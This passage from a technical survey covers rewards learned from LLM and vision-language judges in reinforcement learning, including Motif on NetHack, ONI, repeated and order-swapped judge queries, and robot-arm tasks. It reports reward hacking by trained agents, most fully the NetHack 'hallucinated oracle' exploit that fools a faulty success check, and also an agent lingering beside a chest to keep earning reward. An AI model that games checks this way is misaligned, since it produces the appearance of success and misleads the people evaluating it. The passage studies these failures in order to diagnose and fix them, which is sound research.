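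Klissarov and colleagues think the learned reward helps because it rewards useful actions before they lead to points. Opening a door earns no points, but it leads to rooms where the agent can earn them. An agent trained on the score has to discover this by trial and error, while the LLM's preferences already favor opening doors. A later paper by Klissarov, Hjelm and a different group of colleagues, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), supports this explanation. It compared rewards fitted to LLM preferences with agents' value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. The correlation was stronger for value functions from later in training, when the agents played better. In the word game Wordle, the correlation with a near-optimal player's value function was almost perfect.

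The score still had some influence on the learned reward, because the recorded games came from an agent trained to maximise it and the prompt told the judge to prefer a higher score. When Klissarov and colleagues removed that instruction from the prompt, the agent trained on the learned reward did clearly worse, but still well. Discarding every pair with a screen from a game that scored above 700 made little difference. Performance collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, but this left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the cause may have been too little data rather than poor play in the remaining games.

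The score is also a questionable measure of skill. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that a player can keep raising it forever without leaving the first level, and trains agents to reveal new parts of the map instead. The agents' longer survival and stronger fighting are therefore better evidence for Motif than the score alone.

In the original experiments, Klissarov and colleagues found that success on a task that required reaching the third level of the dungeon rose as the Llama 2 judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. But when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, they found no significant difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters, either on the score or on the search for the oracle described below. Probably the judge only needs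 enough knowledge of NetHack to sort its messages, and the smaller Llama 2 models lacked it.

### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent received 50 points for standing next to the oracle and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the sum of the learned reward and the task's reward succeeded in about 30% of games.

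When Klissarov and colleagues watched these games, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat it, which makes the agent hallucinate. Monsters now appear on its screen as other creatures.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
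4. Stay alive until the monster happens to look like the oracle.

The environment checked for success only by testing whether a neighbouring character appeared to be the oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the check did not account for hallucination. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit.

The learned reward probably helped the agent with the first steps. The messages it values most include several about killing monsters and two prompts to eat a corpse. Encouraging both makes sense in ordinary play, since killing brings experience and a hungry character needs food. No message in the sequence would look like cheating to a judge that reads one pair of messages at a time.

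Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that success during a hallucination didn't count, to see whether the agent could do the real task. The combined reward still trained agents that found the oracle, though less often than before. So the judge's knowledge helped with the intended task, even though the agent had found an easier way to get the points.

### How a reworded prompt changed the behaviour

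Klissarov and colleagues tried a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. It used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show "improvement" rather than "progress" towards the goal. The judge labelled the same 500,000 pairs again, and the rest of the procedure did not change. The new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

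The wording can affect the agent only through the labels. Llama 2 must have answered some pairs differently, perhaps mostly those where it had little information. Asking about uncertainty may also have produced more "None" answers, which make the rewards for the compared messages more similar. The new labels changed the reward for each message, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report how many labels changed or how far the two rewards differ.

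But even a small change could have been enough, because of how the two rewards combine. The task's reward has a weight of 10 and the learned reward a weight of 0.1. Reaching the oracle therefore adds 10 × 50 = 500, while a new message one standard deviation above the average adds 0.1, so one success counts as much as 5,000 such messages. This suggests that the learned reward matters mostly before the first success, when it determines where the agent spends its time. The agent is more likely to come across a yellow mold if the learned reward slightly favors fighting and eating on the first level, and more likely to get near the real oracle if it slightly favors exploring and taking the stairs. Training then reinforces whichever method succeeds first.

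On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. Many kinds of play raise the score, so a small change in the reward moves the agent between strategies that score about the same. The oracle task has few successful strategies, and in this case they were completely different from each other.

Klissarov and colleagues found this problem by looking at what the agent did, and it is difficult to catch with the measures introduced so far. Kendall's tau between the two learned rewards could be close to 1, because a few changed labels out of 500,000 need not reorder many messages. Each reward might also match its own judge almost perfectly. The success rate would not have revealed the problem either, since the environment counted a hallucinated oracle as a success.

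Larger changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. Compared with a prompt that stated no preference, telling the judge to prefer gold led to 106% more gold, telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and telling it to prefer going down led to only 17% more descents. As a side effect, the reward learned from the combat prompt gave a high rank to the game's question about whether to attack the player's own little dog.

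### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the oracle case "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour when an agent trains on them separately, but to unwanted behaviour when it trains on their sum. The agent trained only on the learned reward played a cautious, fairly human game. The agent trained only on the oracle task never discovered the hallucination trick, which only the agent trained on both rewards found.

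The pattern is real, but the oracle reward already had a flaw in its check. An agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably because it almost never earned any reward, so it had nothing to exploit. The learned reward gave the agent enough skill to reach the flaw. A stronger agent might well have exploited it without the judge's help. *AI Finds A Way* similarly concludes that greater competence may let an agent discover new ways to exploit an imperfect reward.

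On this reading, the best remedy is to repair the check, and the version that excludes hallucination did remove the exploit. However, rewording the prompt also avoided the exploit, even with the faulty check still in place, so the choice of learned reward mattered too. A developer who tested each reward separately would have seen nothing wrong with either. Developers also need to test the combination, and to retest it whenever someone rewrites the judge's prompt.

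### When a fixed reward goes stale

Motif's reward depends on games recorded before the new agent was trained, and Klissarov and colleagues kept the reward fixed for simplicity. But the new agent sometimes doubled the score of the agent that supplied the recordings, so it must have reached situations that were rare in them.

More labels from the old games would not necessarily help, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows for chatbots. When a reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences exactly, training finds the best compromise for the behaviour in the data. Once the policy changes, a different compromise would be best. Suppose a network can give only one value to all messages that begin "You see here". On early levels, most of the objects in these messages are junk, so the best value is low. Many are valuable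 deeper down, but labelling more early messages would not raise the value.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting labels while the agent trains. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the most direct remedy. An alternative that needs less labelling is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the behaviour the reward model was trained on, but in a game like NetHack this would also limit how much the agent can improve.

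Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared fixed and updated labels on NetHack. They removed the division by N³ and tried to get the same effect by having the judge compare short sequences of observations instead of single ones, with a prompt telling it to avoid repetitive sequences. The agent did about as well as with the count when labels were collected during training, but its performance collapsed when they were collected beforehand. They attribute the collapse to frequent changes in the policy. They also show theoretically that the gap between the agent and the best possible agent contains a term for the reward's errors in the states the current agent visits, so a reward that was accurate on old data can become "stale".

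But fresh labels alone were not enough. A reward based only on the current observation did equally badly, because one observation can't show whether the agent is repeating itself.

These results help explain why the original Motif worked with a fixed reward. The count term responds to the agent's current behaviour, even though the network doesn't. If the agent starts to seek out one overrated message repeatedly, the reward for that message soon shrinks. This corrects one common error, but it wouldn't help if the agent made each mistake only once per game.

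### Labelling during training

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues built a system called ONI that needs no recorded games. While the agent plays, a second computer running Llama 3.1 8B labels the newest game messages, and the reward changes as the labels arrive. The agent plays about 30,000 steps per second without waiting for labels. This is far more than the LLM can label, so it labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees, or roughly 810,000 messages over two billion steps.

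They tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

| Method | Question to the judge | Reward for a message | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | 1 if the stored label is "helpful", otherwise 0 | Often close to classification, but much worse with 1% of the labels |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a network predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 | Matched Motif on every task except the oracle, and held up with 1% of the labels |
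| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | The output of a network fitted to the comparisons, as in Motif | No significant gain over classification |

All three kept the division by N³. Retrieval is a lookup table, and it worked well because early play repeats the same few messages. A network has the advantage when labels are scarce, because it can generalise from "You kill the newt!" to "You kill the jackal!".

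Ranking's lack of advantage is surprising, because a ranking can express that hundreds of gold pieces are better than two, while a yes-or-no label treats them alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this difference matters little on the early levels, where agents see only a small part of the game's messages. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that comparisons had a much larger advantage over scores from 0 to 5. When they asked an LLM for scores, the resulting reward did nearly as well on simple web tasks but much worse on NetHack. It may be easier for an LLM to judge whether a message is helpful than to decide how many points it deserves.

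The ranking method was also sensitive to which pairs of messages the judge compared. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates from the list of messages, the agent failed to learn. The list contained about 70,000 different messages, so without duplicates each appeared in only about one pair in 35,000, even the blank message, which the agent sees constantly. If the network gets the blank message's reward wrong, the error affects a large share of the agent's training steps. Keeping the duplicates put common messages in more pairs and made their rewards more reliable. A measure such as tau over all distinct messages would hide this problem because it gives a blank message and a very rare one the same weight.

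ONI's main achievement is matching most of Motif's results without the extra billion steps that Motif needed to collect its recordings or a score to train the recording agent on. It doesn't show that updating the reward leads to better play. The ranking version, which is the closest comparison with Motif, did only about as well.

Labelling messages during training doesn't check the LLM's judgments either. ONI's classification version labels each message only once, so it can't detect when the LLM contradicts itself. An LLM that labels messages one at a time would still not flag killing and eating a yellow mold as a mistake. Zheng and colleagues kept the faulty oracle task because it is still a hard test of exploration, so their success rates may count hallucinated oracles as successes.

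### Later work

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) extended Motif from messages to images in *SENSEI*. GPT-4 compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one, and a network learns a reward from its answers. They tested it partly on MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack. In one task, the agent has to find a key and open a chest, which ends the game. An agent trained only on the learned reward often brought the key to the chest and then stayed there without opening it. Being beside the chest with the key counted as interesting and earned reward at every step, while opening the chest stopped the reward.

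The judge was arguably right that this state was interesting. The problem came from rewarding the agent at every step for the state it was in, rather than for the change from one state to the next. Sancaktar and colleagues solved it by adding a second reward for actions with uncertain results, which made the agent try opening the chest. They fitted the judge's reward only once, before exploration began, and left a second round of labelling, using the new agent's behaviour, to future work.

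A judge also needs a description of the task unless it can infer the goal. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) used Motif as a baseline in simple grid worlds and withheld the description of the task. The judge's labels were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so the learned reward contained no useful signal, and fitting the network more closely to those labels would not have helped. Motif's prompt without hints had worked on NetHack because Llama 2 had been trained on text about the game and could infer its goal. A judge has no basis for inferring the goal in a grid world where the task might be to fetch a key or to open a red door.

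Some recent NetHack agents are trained without a judge. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* combines five hand-chosen rewards. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses changes in the game's score to train language agents with skills written as code. Because the score is an imperfect measure of progress, the paper also reports a separate one based on games played by people.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) keeps the LLM but adds the check that Motif lacks. An LLM writes a reward function, an agent trains on it briefly, and a program checks the results for signs of failure. The LLM then revises the function, up to three times. A short run can reveal an agent that hovers beside a chest, but it would be less likely to reveal the hallucination trick, which takes thousands of turns and registers as a success.

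## What contradictory answers do to the reward in simple simulated tasks

ONI's classification version labelled each message once, but *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) has the judge answer the same question several times and uses the contradictions. When the answers conflict, the learned reward for that step of the task shrinks towards zero.

Their judge compares two consecutive states, such as the angle of a pole before and after one push, instead of whole trajectories. In the prompt, they describe the task and both states in words and ask whether the move from the first state to the second was a good one. If the judge answers "yes", they rank the second state higher.

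### From repeated answers to a score gap

A neural network gives every state a score. Suppose the judge compares states A and B several times and prefers A in a share p of its answers. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. The loss for this pair is

loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the repeated answers. Its slope with respect to d is P − p, so the loss falls while P is below p and rises once P is above it. The minimum is at P = p, and solving for the gap gives

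d = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of answers preferring A | Best score gap |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 100% | no upper limit |

Lin and colleagues prove the 50% case, where the loss is the same as Motif's loss for a "None" answer and is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The last row shows the runaway growth from the peg example. A judge that answers only once always produces a share of 0% or 100%, so the loss for a single pair is the same whether the judge was guessing or certain.

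The formula is exact only if no other comparisons constrain the two scores. Suppose the judge is evenly split between A and B, but prefers C to A, D to C, and B to D, each 80% of the time. The best fit then puts B about 0.95 above A. Those three preferences alone would put B 4.16 above A, so the even split reduces the gap but doesn't bring it to zero.

### Rewarding the change in score

The usual approach pays the policy the score of the state it is in, which Lin and colleagues call the direct reward. They pay the change in score instead:

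reward = score now − score one step earlier

The potential-difference reward is the change in score from one state to the next. If the judge's answers about two consecutive states are evenly split, the states get the same score and the reward for the step between them is zero. The direct reward is the score itself, so if both states scored 3, the policy would receive 3 in each. It could then collect a large total reward by staying in a region where the judge's answers don't show which states are better.

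The rewards over an attempt also add up to the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel out. If the scores along the way are 0, 2, 1 and 4, the rewards are 2, −1 and 3, which add up to 4. An agent therefore earns nothing overall by walking in circles or by waiting in a good state, the way the MiniHack agent waited beside the chest.

However, the total is the same whether the policy takes ten steps or a thousand. To encourage the policy to finish sooner, Lin and colleagues subtract a small penalty at every step or discount later rewards. They tested several penalties on one task, using scores fitted to correct rankings. The potential-difference reward trained a successful policy with most of the penalties, but the direct reward failed with many of them.

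The potential-difference reward needs no hand-chosen cut-off, unlike Motif, which cut off every reward below the median. The disagreement between the answers sets the size of the reward. But where the reward is zero, it only avoids misleading the policy, which still has to get through that part of the task by trial and error.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with maps of the scores in a maze. When the judge is always right, the scores rise smoothly along the route to the goal. When its answers are split for every pair, the map is flat. When the answers are split in only one region, the scores outside it still rise towards the goal.

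### Six tasks and four judges

Three of the six tasks are grid worlds, in which an agent walks to a green square. NoLock has no locked doors, Lock has one, and MultiLock has two. The agent has to fetch a key for each locked door. The other three tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Inverted Pendulum a cart balances a pole, in Reacher an arm moves its tip to a target, and in Hopper a one-legged robot hops forward.

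The judges were GPT-4 and three open models, Mixtral and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each answered once about 2,500 to 6,000 pairs per grid world and 1,000 pairs per MuJoCo task. The correct order is known in the grid worlds, so Lin and colleagues could check both the judge's answers and the fitted scores on 1,000 pairs from each:

| Judge | NoLock: judge / fitted scores | Lock: judge / fitted scores | MultiLock: judge / fitted scores |
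| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

With the two stronger judges, policies in the grid worlds learned faster and reached higher final returns when trained on the potential-difference reward than on the direct reward. With Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, neither reward produced a successful policy on Lock or MultiLock.

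The MuJoCo results were closer. The potential-difference reward usually matched or slightly beat the alternatives, and on Reacher it nearly matched the simulator's own reward. On Hopper, the direct reward did better when the judge was Mixtral or Llama 3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt. They had prompted the judge to compare the robot's speed in the two states, and they suspect this led the weaker models to rank going ever faster above moving forward without falling.

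The form of the reward may have contributed. If the score mostly reflects speed, the potential-difference reward, which is the change in score, is positive for speeding up but zero for hopping at a steady speed. A direct reward would stay positive at that steady speed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the potential-difference reward did slightly better on Hopper when the judge was GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B.

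### A learned reward that ranks better than its judge

In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and grid world, the fitted scores ranked states more accurately than the judge whose answers they were fitted to. In the other three, all with GPT-4, the two were equally accurate.

The largest improvement was Mixtral's on NoLock, where the judge's answers were 76% accurate and the scores were 89% accurate. Ignoring ties, whenever the judge and the scores disagree about a pair, one is right and the other is wrong, so they must disagree on at least 13% of pairs, and the scores must be right in most of those cases. Someone who saw only the judge's answers and the scores would count all of these disagreements as judge-reward inconsistency. Refitting the scores to remove all of it would cut their accuracy back to 76%.

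The same thing happened in the contrived example of five attempts in the first section. Here the improvement probably comes from how the network generalises. It gives similar scores to similar states, so one wrong answer about a step towards the key is weighed against right answers about many similar steps. This works only if the wrong answers are scattered. If the judge is wrong about all the steps in some part of the maze, the network learns the error. Pooling also needs some signal, and Llama 3 8B, at 54% on Lock, provided almost none.

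When the judge and the reward disagree, either one may therefore be wrong. Zeng and colleagues treated every inverted pair as an error in the reward. That assumption is reasonable when the reward is a formula of a few weighted terms and the judge is mostly right, but it would have been a bad one with a flexible network and a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time.

### Asking the same question ten times

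To test how far repetition can make up for a weak judge, Lin and colleagues made artificial judges for MultiLock. They took the correct rankings and flipped some at random, leaving between 60% and 90% correct. To get ten answers per question, they made ten copies of the rankings and added errors to each copy separately.

When the rankings were 60% right, policies trained with one answer per question earned a return of about 0, while those trained with ten answers per question earned an almost optimal return.

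Voting explains only part of the improvement. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of ten answers is right about 73% of the time, with ties decided by a coin flip. More than a quarter of the pairs would still be in the wrong order. The rest of the improvement presumably came from the network pooling similar states, as it did for Mixtral.

With unlimited answers, the share of correct answers for every pair would settle at 60%, and every reward gap would settle at 0.41 in the right direction. A judge that is barely better than chance on every pair would therefore be enough if it gave enough answers. A real judge may not beat chance on every pair.

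Lin and colleagues also had Mixtral answer each question five times, on four sets of pairs. The potential-difference reward with five answers trained policies faster and to higher returns than the versions with one answer, and the improvement was largest on Lock. Some of Mixtral's errors must therefore vary from one answer to the next, but the runs don't show how many do.

### When the judge repeats its mistakes

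If the judge ranks the worse state higher in 80% of its answers, the formula gives a gap of 1.39 in the wrong direction. The loss reflects only how consistent the judge's answers are with each other, so a consistent error produces a strong and misleading reward.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out what repetition can achieve for questions with two possible answers. The average accuracy of a single answer is not enough to predict it, as two imaginary judges show:

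| | Right 60% of the time on every pair | Always right on 60% of pairs, always wrong on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of one answer | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of a majority of ten | 73% | 60% |
| Pairs on which two answers differ | 48% | 0% |
| Pairs on which two answers are both wrong | 16% | 40% |

The last two rows suggest a quick test, in which a researcher asks the judge some questions with known answers, each one twice. Liu proves that a majority of three must beat a single answer if cases with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as cases with two wrong ones. The first judge passes, since 48 is more than twice 16, and the second fails. The test assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent draws, which may not be true if a provider reuses earlier computations.

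Real judges are somewhere in between. The two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. On many pairs, one or both models gave the same verdict all 50 times, while on others the verdicts split almost evenly. It took 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50, which may itself be wrong.

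Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured the repeated errors directly. Their judges read long records of a coding agent's work and decided whether the agent had met a written requirement. With nine votes instead of one, five of six judges gained 0.6 to 4.0 points of accuracy. The sixth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points.

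Peng and colleagues separated the questions that model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The second group made up 19.8% of the total. A single answer in this group was right only 10.5% of the time, so the judge mostly repeated the same mistake on each question, and voting removed the occasional right answers. In Lin and colleagues' formula, 10.5% corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 in the wrong direction.

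Using several different judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, on questions that people often disagree about. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

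Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, into an effective number of votes with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). Nine judges count as 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would count as about 2.6. Peng and colleagues found less overlap among stronger models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had 16% to 21% of their errors in common on average, so mixing judges may help more on some tasks than on others.

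### Which errors do the most damage

Two judges with the same accuracy can produce very different rankings, depending on which pairs they get wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The more their errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality, the worse the fitted Bradley-Terry ranking became. This is because reversing one verdict in the Bradley-Terry model changes the log-likelihood by the size of the true gap, so an error on a near-tie changes it very little.

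Real judges contradict themselves mostly on near-ties. Brocai and Becker had judges compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, then repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in difficulty, and on 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of all pairs, yet its final ranking was nearly as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which did so on 78%. How often a judge contradicts itself overall is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its ranking will be.

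This is only partly reassuring for Lin and colleagues' method, which compares only neighbouring states. The order of each pair determines the reward for that step, so an error on a close pair rewards the policy for a step backwards. But the rewards add up to the difference between the first and last scores, so if the scores are right over longer distances, the policy later loses what it gained from the error.

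In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) measured how such errors affect the trained policy. In one experiment, a small vision-language model compared images of a cart balancing a pole. It was wrong on 45.8% of pairs, mostly pairs of nearly identical images, and the policy still reached a return of −201 (closer to zero is better). With the same share of errors spread evenly at random, the return was −2,237.

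Errors on close pairs can also do more harm than random ones. Li and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with wrong labels on the 30% of pairs that the current learned reward scored most alike. Its return was 182, compared with 473 for 30% random errors. "Close" here means close in the learned reward's scores, which differs from Brocai and Becker's meaning and explains the apparent conflict with their result. A reward still being trained gives similar scores to many attempts of very different quality, and wrong labels on those pairs stop it from learning the difference. However, a simulated walking robot did better with these errors than with random ones.

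### Swapping the order of two attempts

Lin and colleagues draw their pairs from across the task, including states an untrained policy would never reach. Outside a simulator this is rarely possible, so the judge has to compare what the policy has actually done.

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that contradictory answers cause problems early in training. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, trains a simulated robot arm on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads two ten-step segments of the arm's behavior as lists of coordinates and picks the one that better achieves the goal.

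At first nearly all attempts fail in uninteresting ways. In one pair, the arm drifts upwards in the first segment and moves slightly back and to the left in the second, and it gets nowhere near the button in either. There is no good answer to which is better. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. On the button task, the judge's labels matched those computed from the simulator's own reward only 58.2% of the time, and the policy stayed poor throughout training. (The simulator's reward names a winner even when the difference is tiny, so some of these "errors" are debatable.)

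Their first remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, with the order of the segments swapped. The program keeps the label if the judge picks the same segment both times and otherwise discards the pair.

Swapping the order of the options can reveal an error that repetition misses. A judge that always prefers the first option will give the same answer a hundred times if the order stays fixed, which counts as certainty in the formula. If the order is swapped half the time, its answers split evenly and the best gap is zero. GPT-4o-mini showed a weaker form of this bias in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Swapping does not help against a mistake about the task itself, such as thinking that the arm should move away from the button, because the judge would make it in either order.

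The check raised label accuracy on the button task from 58.2% to 64.8% by removing pairs, not by making the judge better at comparing attempts. In the full system, it discarded 34% to 38% of pairs.

Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the contradictory pairs and labelling them as ties, which is in effect what Lin and colleagues do. This made learning the reward less efficient. A tie label pulls the two attempts' rewards together, which is right if the attempts are equally good but wrong if the judge failed to detect a difference. A discarded pair has no effect, so other comparisons can still separate the two attempts. Early in training, the judge often misses differences, and labelling a third of all pairs as ties would flatten the reward just when the policy most needs guidance.

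### Attempts that the LLM invents

The check only removes bad comparisons, and with it alone the policy still failed to master the button task. The second remedy is to have the LLM write a better attempt. Given the preferred segment's starting position, the LLM invents ten steps that lead more directly to the goal. A program checks the format, and the invented segment is added to the data as preferred over the real one.

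No judge confirms this label, and the invented movement may be physically impossible. This is less serious than it might seem, because the segment is used only to train the reward, which depends only on the states in it, and the policy never has to copy the movement. Inventing the segment provides a pair with a large difference in quality at a time when the policy can't produce one. Tu and colleagues scored the invented segments with the simulator's reward and found them better on average than the real segments the judge had preferred.

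On the button task, adding invented segments raised the accuracy of the judge's labels for real pairs from 64.8% to 72.3%, although the judge and its prompt did not change. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain to a better reward training a better policy, whose attempts differ more and are easier to compare.

| Task | Label accuracy with neither swap check nor invented segments | With the swap check only | With invented segments only | With both |
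| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button Press | 58.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Door Open | not reported | 60.6% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Door Unlock | not reported | 66.3% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Handle Pull | not reported | 65.9% | 61.1% | 67.7% |

The invented segments mattered most for the policy, and success rates were very low without them. When training used only invented segments, the policy improved quickly at first, but training often became unstable, so the comparisons of real attempts were still useful.

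Across eight tasks, the full method did about as well as training on labels computed from the simulator's reward, though it learned more slowly on some. The LLM's answers cost about $2 per training run. The larger GPT-4o produced more accurate labels and more ties on a drawer-opening task, but cost about 20 times as much per token.

Even with both remedies, many labels are still wrong. If the 72.3% on the button task covers only pairs that passed the check, the judge gave the same wrong verdict in both orders on about 18% of all pairs. But label accuracy did not determine success. Door Open had the least accurate labels of the four tasks in the table, yet its policies succeeded in 89.5% of attempts, compared with 57.1% for Handle Pull.

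## Robot rewards learned from comparisons of camera images

The judges in the earlier robot cases read text, such as lists of coordinates or descriptions of a final state. Some tasks are very hard to describe this way. The shape of a half-folded cloth depends on the positions of hundreds of points, which a robot can't simply look up outside a simulator. Robots usually have a camera, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, to judge pictures. For a new task, a person writes only a short statement of the goal.

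### Two questions about two images

The method, also called RL-VLM-F, starts with a random policy and a random reward network. While the policy acts, a program stores a camera image of every state. At intervals (every 4,000 steps in the robot-arm tasks) it draws 40 random pairs of stored images and queries the VLM twice about each pair:

1. The VLM looks at both images, describes them, and explains whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
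2. The VLM reads its own explanation and answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if the text is unsure or there is no difference.

When Wang and colleagues asked for the explanation and the label in a single query, success rates were lower on three of the four tasks where they tried this.

The program discards the pairs labelled −1 and fits the reward network to the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then recomputes the reward for all stored experience, and the policy continues training.

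The network's final step maps every reward to the range from −1 to 1. The rewards of two images can therefore differ by at most 2, so the predicted probability that one beats the other can't exceed 88%. This limits the runaway growth that unanimous verdicts caused in the peg example.

### Results on seven tasks

In the simplest task, a cart balances a pole. In three others, a simulated robot arm must open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, or sweep a cube into a hole. The last three involve materials that change shape: folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini Pro judged every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and GPT-4V replaced it.

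Most of the baselines turn an image or video into a score directly. One uses the same VLM to score each image from 0 to 1, then trains a network to predict the scores. Two others use CLIP and BLIP-2, models that convert images and sentences into lists of numbers, and reward similarity between the image and the goal statement. RoboCLIP does the same with a video of the whole attempt. For an upper limit, Wang and colleagues also trained policies on preference labels computed from each task's own reward.

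RL-VLM-F beat all the score-based methods on every task, and it matched or exceeded the supposed upper limit on every task except the cloth task. CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only the pole task. When the VLM scored images directly, the learned reward for the drawer task stayed at zero throughout, probably because the VLM had given most of the images a score of 0. A comparison can still distinguish between two images in which the drawer is nearly shut.

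Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the robot-arm tasks for *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. RL-VLM-F's results were similar to those Wang and colleagues had reported on the drawer and the cube, but its success rate on the ball was lower. CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than previously reported. The advantage of comparisons over similarity scores is therefore probably smaller than the earlier results suggested.

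On the cube task, RL-VLM-F did better than the policy trained on labels from the task's own reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the task's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. The VLM judged only how close the cube was to the hole. Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy against rewards of this kind, so some of the judge's "errors" may be improvements.

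### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. On every task, the VLM gave more correct labels than wrong ones. As the difference grew, correct labels generally became more common, while wrong labels and abstentions became rarer. The researchers also tracked the learned reward through an expert's attempt, where it should rise steadily. It rose overall, but noisily, with many small dips. It peaked at the point of greatest progress for the drawer and the ball, but not for the cube.

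In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) took 100 images from expert attempts at each task and had a small open VLM compare every image with every other, in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task.

| Task | Judge | Chose the second image | No preference | Correct, excluding "no preference" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
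| Press a button | Ovis2 16B | 81% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 16B | 94% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 16B | 93% | 1% | 47.7% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 16B | 89% | 0.3% | 48.5% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL 8B | 40% | 6% | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL 8B | 41% | 6% | 70.2% |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL 8B | 56% | 7% | 60.4% |

Ovis2 almost always chose the second image, and a judge that always did so would be right 49.5% of the time. It also almost never abstained, even on the drawer and the door, where its labels were no better than chance, so the option to abstain did little to filter out unreliable labels.

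A swap check keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same image in both orders. On the window task, this check could recover a small set of good labels from Ovis2, even though its accuracy was only 54.7%. A pair that passes must produce one answer of "first image" and one of "second image". Ovis2 answered "first image" only 639 times, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13%, could pass. A pair that fails produces one right and one wrong answer, so all of the judge's advantage over chance must come from pairs that pass. For accuracy to reach 54.7%, at least 90% of those pairs must have the right label.

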